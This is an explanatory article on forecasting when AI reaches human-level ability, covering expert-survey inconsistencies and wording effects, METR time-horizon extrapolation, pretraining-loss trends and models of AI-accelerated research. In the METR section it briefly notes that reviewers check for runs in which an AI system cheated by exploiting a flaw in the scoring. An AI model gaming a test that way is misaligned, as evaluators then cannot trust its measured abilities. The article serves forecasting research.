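In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for full automation was more than 60 years after the date for HLMI, and in 2023 it was 69 years after. These forecasts are inconsistent, because a job consists of tasks. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The organisers assigned the two questions at random, so the gap doesn't come from asking different kinds of people. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations.

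Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point out that the questions differed in more than their definitions. Respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the others did not. The question about full automation also came at the end of a series. Respondents had already dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may find it harder to believe that machines will soon do everything. (The category that respondents named most often as a late one was computer and mathematical work, which is close to their own.)

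Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption, which is an easy mistake to make. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe the full-automation date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's wording rules this out.

A separate question in the survey gives some support to the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24-year forecast for HLMI than to the 93-year forecast for full automation, though it concerns individual areas of AI rather than all human work.

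### Asking for a year or for a probability

The organisers also split respondents at random between two ways of answering. Half gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. People with settled beliefs would describe the same curve either way, but these are the median answers that Adamczewski found in the raw data:

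| Asked for a year | Median answer | Asked for a probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

The typical person in the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the typical person in the second gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. After Grace and colleagues fitted and averaged the curves, the two groups reached a 50% chance at 17 and 34 years, or about 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight.

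Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. A list of dates that runs to 40 years may make people think a wait that long is normal, but the survey didn't test this. The pattern appears in other questions too. For retail sales jobs, people asked for a probability gave a median 50% chance of automation by 2043. About 85% of people asked for a year gave an earlier date.

Other AI questions are even more sensitive to format. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower if they had seen the odds of some unlikely events as examples.

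### From three answers to a headline date

The survey's organisers fit a curve to each respondent's three answers, then take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date, 2047, is the year in which this mean reaches 50%, not a date that any respondent gave.

Adamczewski changed these steps one at a time to see which mattered. The curve fitting made little difference to the group result, although it looks the most suspicious. The organisers used a gamma curve, which has two adjustable numbers and so can match any two points but usually not all three. It turned one respondent's 90% chance within 150 years into 99.98%. Most of the fits were acceptable, though, so substituting curves that pass through all three points hardly changed the group result.

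The choice between a mean and a median makes a much bigger difference. Suppose three researchers give AI a 1%, 5% and 60% chance of reaching some milestone by 2040. The mean is 22% and the median is 5%, because one optimist pulls up the mean. If they give 30%, 95% and 99% by 2100, the mean is 75% and the median is 95%, because one doubter pulls down the mean. The mean therefore makes early dates look more likely, and late dates less likely, than the median does.

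By the survey's own method, the chance of full automation of labour doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski found that the answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty. The median date falls in the 2110s largely because the clusters are similar in size, and few of these researchers may expect full automation around then.

Averaging the years themselves would be worse, because some people answered "never", which the organisers recorded as 100 million years. The mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70 years.

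Adamczewski's own version uses medians and gives the task and occupation questions equal weight. It gives a 50% chance by 2073, 26 years later than the published HLMI date. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and moderate confidence in combining the questions. Combining them makes sense if they describe the same event, but if they don't, 2073 is a compromise between the dates of two different events and doesn't predict either one.

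However, there is a practical argument for a single figure. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cite the survey, and seven of them gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the HLMI date, 2047, and one also gave the later date, 2116. Anyone who learns about the survey from other papers will probably see only the earlier date.

### The series of medians since 2012

People often line up the results of successive surveys to show that experts' dates are getting earlier. The main surveys gave these dates for even odds:

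| Survey | Human-level AI | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040 | Not asked |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| Survey of machine learning researchers, 2019 | 2060 | Not given |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first two rows are not comparable, so they don't show that experts became much more cautious. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar than doing every task. They also surveyed different people. Of their 170 responses, 72 came from participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose median was 2040. The medians for the other three groups were 2048 for attendees of a philosophy conference, 2050 for members of the Greek AI association and 2050 for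 highly cited AI authors. The AGI conference participants had the highest response rate (65%, compared with 10% for the Greek association), so the group with the earliest date had the most influence on the result.

An earlier poll shows how much the audience and the wording can affect the answers. Müller and Bostrom obtained the results of the poll, which was taken at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 50 years after the workshop that founded the field of AI. Participants were asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. About 41% said in more than 50 years, and another 41% said never.

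Even the same people can change their answers a great deal. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports the 2019 survey, found that new respondents gave almost the same date as the 2016 sample. But when the organisers again asked people who had answered in 2016, the combined date from this group moved from 2062 to 2076. This 14-year delay attracted far less attention than the 13-year shift to an earlier date between 2022 and 2023.

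A drop in the forecast number of years until HLMI can also be misleading. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) describes the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date was only about two years earlier. According to the same post, its headline was biased because it left out the much later answers about full automation.

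### The 13-year move

The move from 2060 to 2047 was too large to be sampling noise. Grace and colleagues found that, among respondents who had given years, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times. The 2023 survey invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two held much the same views as the rest.

Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, which gave researchers new evidence about what AI could do. The releases also brought heavy publicity and two widely signed letters about AI risk, which may have changed what researchers thought a reasonable person could say about AI. It is hard to tell from a survey how much of a change in answers came from the new evidence and how much came from this shift in what seemed reasonable to say.

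The answers about particular jobs suggest that the evidence did matter. In the same group of respondents, the date for automating AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier, compared with six years for surgeons, three and a half for retail salespeople, and no change for truck drivers. We would expect roughly this pattern from people who had just seen language models improve a lot, with no comparable improvement in driving.

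The expected dates for the 32 individual tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks the date moved later. Most of these dates were only a few years away, so they could not have moved much earlier. But when Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, they found that researchers now expected 15 of them later, while expecting HLMI sooner. Both can be true, because the date of HLMI depends only on the last task that machines learn to do. It seems more likely that respondents answered the general question without working through what HLMI would require.

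So the direction of the 2023 change probably reflects something researchers had learned, but its size is much less informative, because changing the question's format moves the date by 17 years.

### Who answers the surveys

Of the 18,459 people the organisers could reach, 2,778 (about 15%) took part in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. A low rate does little harm if the people who ignore a survey have the same opinions as those who answer it.

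The organisers tried to make that more likely by offering $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes, sending several reminders, and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. Few people who started the survey abandoned it, and 96% of those who saw a typical question answered it.

They then looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Citation counts had no significant effect on HLMI dates, so the shortage of prominent researchers probably didn't change the result much. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

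Checks of this kind can't show what the missing 85% think. In *FAQ* (2025), a defence of the survey's methods, Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which around 10% of non-respondents may have declined because of their opinions, but doubts that the true figure is that high. Enthusiasts don't seem to have dominated the answers, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. Participation bias may shift the date by some years, but these checks don't suggest an effect as large as that of the wording.

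### A vote share reported as a probability

Wording can also mislead the people who report a survey. In one of LEAP's first questions, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They were asked to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match when 2030 came. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported their answers as the probability of each scenario, with the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and finds new cures for cancer.

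Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed the problem, and titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, worked through the consequences. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Adapting titotal's figures, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is:

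0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

LEAP scored this question by squared error, which makes 36% the expert's best answer. If it had used absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. Neither matches the 23% chance that the expert gives to rapid progress. An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

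Few panellists probably did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. The original report gave one description of the question in the text and another in a footnote, and both were wrong. Some panellists probably answered the question they expected to see, so titotal argues that nobody can be sure what the 23% means.

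The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording of its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the organisers a result to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger of the institute added that even someone who would call progress rapid whatever happened can still give a useful forecast of the panel's vote. He also pointed out that the report's main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, so an error in one of its 18 questions doesn't overturn them.

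Those are good reasons to ask about the vote, but the answer still isn't a probability. A person who says 50% might think that rapid progress has a 50% chance of happening and that the panel will recognise it if it happens, or that the panel will choose at random. titotal suggests asking people directly for the chance of each scenario, then adding a second question that the organisers can score.

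The correction doesn't address another of Bouchard's objections. Even the slow scenario has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030. Panellists who expected much less progress had to count that as "slow" because there was no lower option. Offering three scenarios that all contain a good deal of progress may also have led people to expect more.

### Three forecasts of AGI

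LEAP's later question about AGI avoids the first problem because experts give the probability that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. But they are still forecasting a vote, so an expert who expects AGI in 2045 and expects the panel to take five years to accept it should answer 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's main definition of the event compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote refers to the top human performance.

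Two of Google DeepMind's founders give much earlier dates. Shane Legg sees a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, will arrive before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). Demis Hassabis means something more demanding by AGI, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity.

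| Forecast | What the AI must be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | The mental tasks people can typically do | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Everything human minds can do, including major discoveries | Within two to three years |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Outdo the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens by then |

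Legg and Hassabis can easily both be right, since AI would meet the lower standard first. Legg and the median LEAP expert can also both be right. An AI that matched a typical adult in 2027 might still be worse than a good tax lawyer or cost twenty times as much, in which case LEAP's definition would exclude it. But for the 2050 date to hold as well, going from matching typical adults to matching strong professionals would have to take more than twenty years.

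Hassabis's forecast is much harder to reconcile with LEAP's. A machine that could derive general relativity from the physics of 1911, and do everything else a human mind can do, would meet nearly all of LEAP's requirements for ability. It would still have to go on sale at an acceptable price and convince half the panel, but those conditions could add several years, hardly two decades. The LEAP figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so if Hassabis is right, most of the panel will have been badly wrong about the technology. Superforecasters would have done little better, since they also gave AGI an 80% chance this century, with a median of 2047.

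Forecasts can also use the same term for different things. The AI Futures Project reports a median HLMI date of 2030, 17 years before ESPAI's. The project's date doesn't cover physical work, so optimism may not explain the whole gap.

### Disagreement under a shared definition

People who saw identical wording still gave very different dates, so definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Among the ESPAI respondents who gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years, or from 2030 to 2073. Respondents seem not to have realised how far apart they were. When Grace and colleagues asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

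Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their review. People with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often have very different timelines.

These people may still agree about what AI will do next year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027 whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Two such people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about how much work remains after AI achieves them.

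## Extending a trend line to a date

The most common way to date a future AI milestone is to fit a line to past growth, extend it, and see when it reaches a chosen threshold. Moravec did this with computing prices in 1988. The best-known version today uses METR's time horizons, which measure the tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. The arithmetic is simple, so people who get different dates usually disagree about how fast the trend is or where the threshold should be.

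### How METR measures a time horizon

METR needs to know how long each task takes people and how often each AI system completes it. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who finish it. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long.

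These people start each task with no background, so their times are closer to a new employee's or freelancer's than to those of someone who knows the project. METR therefore thinks it probably overstates how long the tasks would take an expert. Leaving out failed attempts lowers the estimates, since a person who gives up after six hours adds nothing to the average.

Each AI system then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Success gets rarer as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in its simplest form is:

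chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%, so it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

The gap between the two can be large. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that b is about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take people about half a minute. The far end of a fitted curve is not very trustworthy, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short.

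A 50% horizon is also an average across tasks, so the success rate on a particular task can be far from 50%. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who has learned which tasks suit the model can therefore do much better than 50%.

### How wide the error bars are

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and gave new estimates for 14 models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The upper limit is 2.3 times the estimate, an improvement on 4.4 times with the old tasks.

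The improvement did not carry over to the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The estimate for it was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The model could do nearly every task in the set, so few were left to show where it starts to fail. The lengths of the long tasks are also the least reliable, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more and had to estimate the rest.

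METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, and found models' abilities increasingly hard to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Horizons at 80% success are shorter and still within range, so the starting figure is the 3 hours and 6 minutes measured for Anthropic's Mythos preview.

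### The formula and a worked example

If a horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a threshold is:

months to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. With a present value of 3.1 hours at 80% success in April 2026 and a threshold of one working month, or 167 hours, the ratio is 54, which is 5.75 doublings. The horizon reaches a working month in 23 months if each doubling takes four months, and in 40 months if each takes seven. A working year of about 2,000 hours is 12 times as long as a working month, which adds 3.6 doublings.

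| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17 months (September 2027) | 28 months (August 2028) |
| 4 months | 23 months (March 2028) | 37 months (May 2029) |
| 7 months | 40 months (August 2029) | 65 months (September 2031) |

Because the date depends on a logarithm, errors move it less than one might expect. If the true present value is half of METR's estimate, the date moves later by only one doubling time. But some of the uncertainties are much larger than a factor of two. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, about the same as the difference between a threshold of a month and one of a year. The choice of success rate also matters. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and a gap of that size moves the date by about ten months if horizons double every four months.

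Nobody could have confirmed the result with the tasks METR was using in May, because the trend line extends to tasks that take a working month, ten times the length at which METR's measurements became unreliable.

### When the trend changes speed

METR tried several shapes of curve on models released between 2019 and March 2025 and found that steady doubling fitted far better than a straight line. It also fitted better than a hyperbolic curve, in which growth feeds on itself. The speed of the doubling depends on where the fit begins and which tasks go into it:

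| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the top row match partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. In the other rows, the doubling time is about a fifth shorter with the revised tasks, even though both figures are based on mostly the same models. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering early points and raising later ones makes the trend line steeper, which shortens the doubling time.

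The speed-up after 2024 also appears in other data. Epoch AI dates it to the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Companies also began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration. It comes from a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

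In early 2025 it was hard to tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often put forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and they turned out too slow. Cotra allowed less for the faster trend in January 2026, when the best measured 50% horizon was about five hours. The long-run pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra's median was 24, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, which made Cotra's forecast look much too low. If the horizon doubled every four months from that February estimate, it would exceed 60 hours by December.

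Forecasters who average two plausible doubling times may produce a date that they don't find likely. Someone undecided between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time could use 5.5 months and say that AI will be able to do tasks that take a working month in 32 months. Giving both 23 months and 40 months, with a probability for each, would tell readers more.

Forecasters who expected further acceleration have also been wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled that there were reasonable arguments in early 2025 for expecting the 50% horizon to jump to eight hours by that August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. A reply to tdo noted that the accelerating curve in AI 2027 put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The record 80% horizon was still 1.5 hours in April 2026, shortly before METR published the Mythos result.

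There may also be less acceleration than the industry-wide trend suggests. In a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger broke down Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, attributes most of Anthropic's present pace to AI doing research. But nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning models a year after OpenAI. If so, each company has sped up once, and a forecaster should extend the new slope without making it steeper.

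### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a series of measurements with an even sharper bend. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining loss is the average of −log(p), where log is the natural logarithm and p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. Lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gives the right piece a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a 60% chance has a loss of 0.51.

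OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown. A fall of 0.1 takes four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

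The steeper trend has several possible explanations, which imply different futures. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI used up a backlog of research in five or six months, so the steep trend shouldn't continue for long. If AI-assisted research caused the break, the trend could continue or get steeper. A few more models would help distinguish these two explanations, since a backlog eventually runs out.

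The bend might also come partly from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into pieces, and the loss figures may not fully correct for that.

Even a perfect measurement of loss would leave out the gains from the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on this later stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. Much of that gain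 came from reinforcement learning.

The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Someone who extended that trend line would have concluded that AI was stagnating, even though the time horizons METR measured were doubling every few months.

### Percentage scores

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions answered correctly, and a percentage can't keep doubling. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a slow approach to the maximum. Todd thinks some forecasts were too low partly because forecasters didn't appreciate this. On such a curve, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

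The reason is easier to see in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Going from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04, and going from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25. Going from 10% to 12% multiplies them by only 1.23. Suppose a model starts at 2% and its odds double every four months:

| Months | Score if odds double | Score on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 4% | 4% |
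| 8 | 8% | 6% |
| 12 | 14% | 8% |
| 16 | 25% | 10% |
| 20 | 40% | 12% |
| 24 | 57% | 14% |

After eight months, the two forecasts are so close that hardly anyone could tell which was right. After two years, one is four times the other. Near the top of the scale, the error is in the opposite direction, because a straight line drawn through the steep middle of the curve soon passes 100%.

Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, show that extending a trend can work well but depends on both the type of curve and the starting point. The best score rose from 2% to about 40% during 2025. Adding the same number of points again would give 78% at the end of 2026, while multiplying the odds of a correct answer by the same factor again would give 96%. AI systems had reached 94% by September 2026. But OpenAI had announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model around the start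 of 2025, and a forecaster who used that as the starting point would have got only about 57% for the end of 2026, even with the odds method.

Benchmarks also don't last long enough to show a long trend. Sarma and colleagues note that the leading ones often saturate within two years of release, so anyone forecasting five years ahead has to assume that the pace of progress on one test will continue on harder tests that nobody has written yet. Time horizons have no fixed maximum in principle, but METR still has to keep adding longer tasks.

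### What the threshold stands for

A forecaster picks a working month as the threshold because a system that can do month-long tasks seems likely to be able to do something important, such as replace a software engineer. This is a guess about what a test result means, not something derived from the formula, and more data on the trend won't show whether it is right.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give an example of such a guess changing. One of their milestones is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo had assumed that this would require an 80% horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut the requirement to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, which moves the forecast about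 six months earlier at his new doubling time of four months.

He had also shortened the doubling time, from 5.5 months, partly because of Opus 4.6. For a threshold of one working year, starting from 3.1 hours, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 14 months. The actual forecast comes from a larger model that accounts for AI speeding up research, and its median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One impressive AI system can reasonably change both assumptions, because it may show that progress is faster and that less progress is needed. But if its results are a fluke, both assumptions will be wrong in the same direction.

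Real abilities are even harder to infer from loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A forecaster could correctly extend OpenAI's line to 2028 and still not know what the resulting model could do.

### Clean tasks and real work

Critics argue that the time horizon measures unusually tidy work, and METR largely agrees. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that a computer can't score. In METR's own research, AI did worse on messier tasks, and its performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

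Transformer's *Against the METR graph* looks only at the messier half of the tasks in METR's 2025 data. No model succeeded at more than 30% of them. Transformer argues that this should have been the headline result, because METR itself considers messiness part of what separates its tasks from hard real work. The models in that data are now well out of date.

But newer models still struggle with real assignments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports similar results from METR's November update. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

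Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, quantified the gap using data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI's performance on their internal work. METR hadn't measured the newest models, so Naam estimated their horizon from their scores on other benchmarks and got 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. The central estimates from the internal work were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the benchmark-based estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

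The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, so the exact ratios don't mean much. Naam also responds to objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, which would make 80% success hard to reach at any task length. But METR's measured 3.1 hours for Mythos is still about 15 times as long as 12 minutes.

A constant gap of a factor of 133 would only delay the date by about seven doublings, or 28 months at four months per doubling. At that pace, the horizon for internal work would grow from 12 minutes in September 2026 to a working month around the end of 2029. Naam's more serious objection is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, each doubling will take longer and the gap will keep widening.

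METR's research on other fields gives some support to a constant gap. METR found similar exponential growth in those fields, though their horizons started at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Each factor of ten adds 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months if horizons double every four months.

Most people who relied on judgement have done worse than the trend. In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast the record 80% horizon at the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, which would grow to 3.4 hours by December if it doubled every seven months, or 6.4 hours if it doubled every four. The medians of the experts and superforecasters almost exactly matched the older seven-month trend, although METR had published evidence of a faster one.

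The panel's forecasts for an eight-hour horizon were later than either trend implies. At the slower pace, doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours, the horizon reaches eight hours by September 2027, but the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. For the median expert to be right, growth from Mythos's horizon would have to slow to about one doubling every three years.

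This record shows that trends are good at predicting METR's results, which is what LEAP asked about. It doesn't address Naam's doubt that we can learn much about ordinary work from those results. A forecaster who cares about ordinary work would do better to extend a trend in the companies' internal data, but Naam's comparison covers only five months of that data, far too few to project a trend to 2030.

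## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters who extend a trend line assume that the pace of progress stays the same or changes in a way they choose. But if AI systems do part of the work of improving AI, the pace depends on how good those systems already are. Several forecasters have modelled this feedback, and their predicted dates have moved by years in both directions since April 2025.

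Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors" (2020) was an influential forerunner, though it based its forecast mainly on computing power. Cotra used biological quantities, such as the number of operations a brain performs in a lifetime, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level system. She then projected that chip prices would fall, budgets would grow, and better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. She forecast the year in which the largest affordable training run would be big enough, with a median of about 2050.

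In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040, partly because she lowered the bar for what an AI system would have to do. A system that could do most AI research might soon produce the remaining abilities, so there was less reason to require one that could do everything. The date then depends on how much AI speeds up research, and trends in computing power provide little evidence about that.

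### How the loop works

Researchers at an AI laboratory think of possible improvements, write code, run experiments and keep what works. Better AI does some of this work faster, so the laboratory finds the next improvement sooner, and the improved AI then speeds up the following round.

Several things slow the loop down. Experiments need computing power, and a researcher who works faster doesn't get more chips. Some training runs take weeks however quickly someone designs them. Researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last.

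A small example shows how much depends on the balance between these forces. Suppose a milestone is ten steps away and the first step takes a year. Each completed step makes research 30% faster, but the next step needs 20% more work. The second step then takes 1.2 ÷ 1.3 = 0.92 years, the third takes 0.85, and all ten take 7.2 years. The table changes only the amount of extra work:

| Extra work for each new step | Time for ten steps | Time for twenty steps |
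|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 20% | 7.2 years | 10.4 years |
| 30% | 10 years | 20 years |
| 40% | 14.3 years | 44 years |

Changing the extra work per step by ten percentage points moves the ten-step date by two to four years, and nobody can measure the difficulty of future research that precisely. The results differ even more over twenty steps. If the extra work is less than the 30% gain in speed, each step is shorter than the one before. At 10% extra work, the total time never exceeds six and a half years, however many steps there are. If the extra work is more than 30%, each step takes longer than the one before, even though AI still helps.

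The gain in speed is also hard to estimate because faster researchers do not speed up everything equally. Cotra assumed that AI had doubled a company's overall pace of progress and worked out how much faster its researchers must be. Overall progress comes from better software and more computing power in training, and the researchers speed up only the software. If the two normally contribute equally, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, since (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three times.

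Finding better software takes both labour and experiments. In a common economic formula that gives the two equal weight, progress with a fixed number of chips rises with the square root of labour. Making software improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Because the faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raised the figure to about ten. Ten times as much labour here means that each researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading, which is worth much more than hiring ten times as many people.

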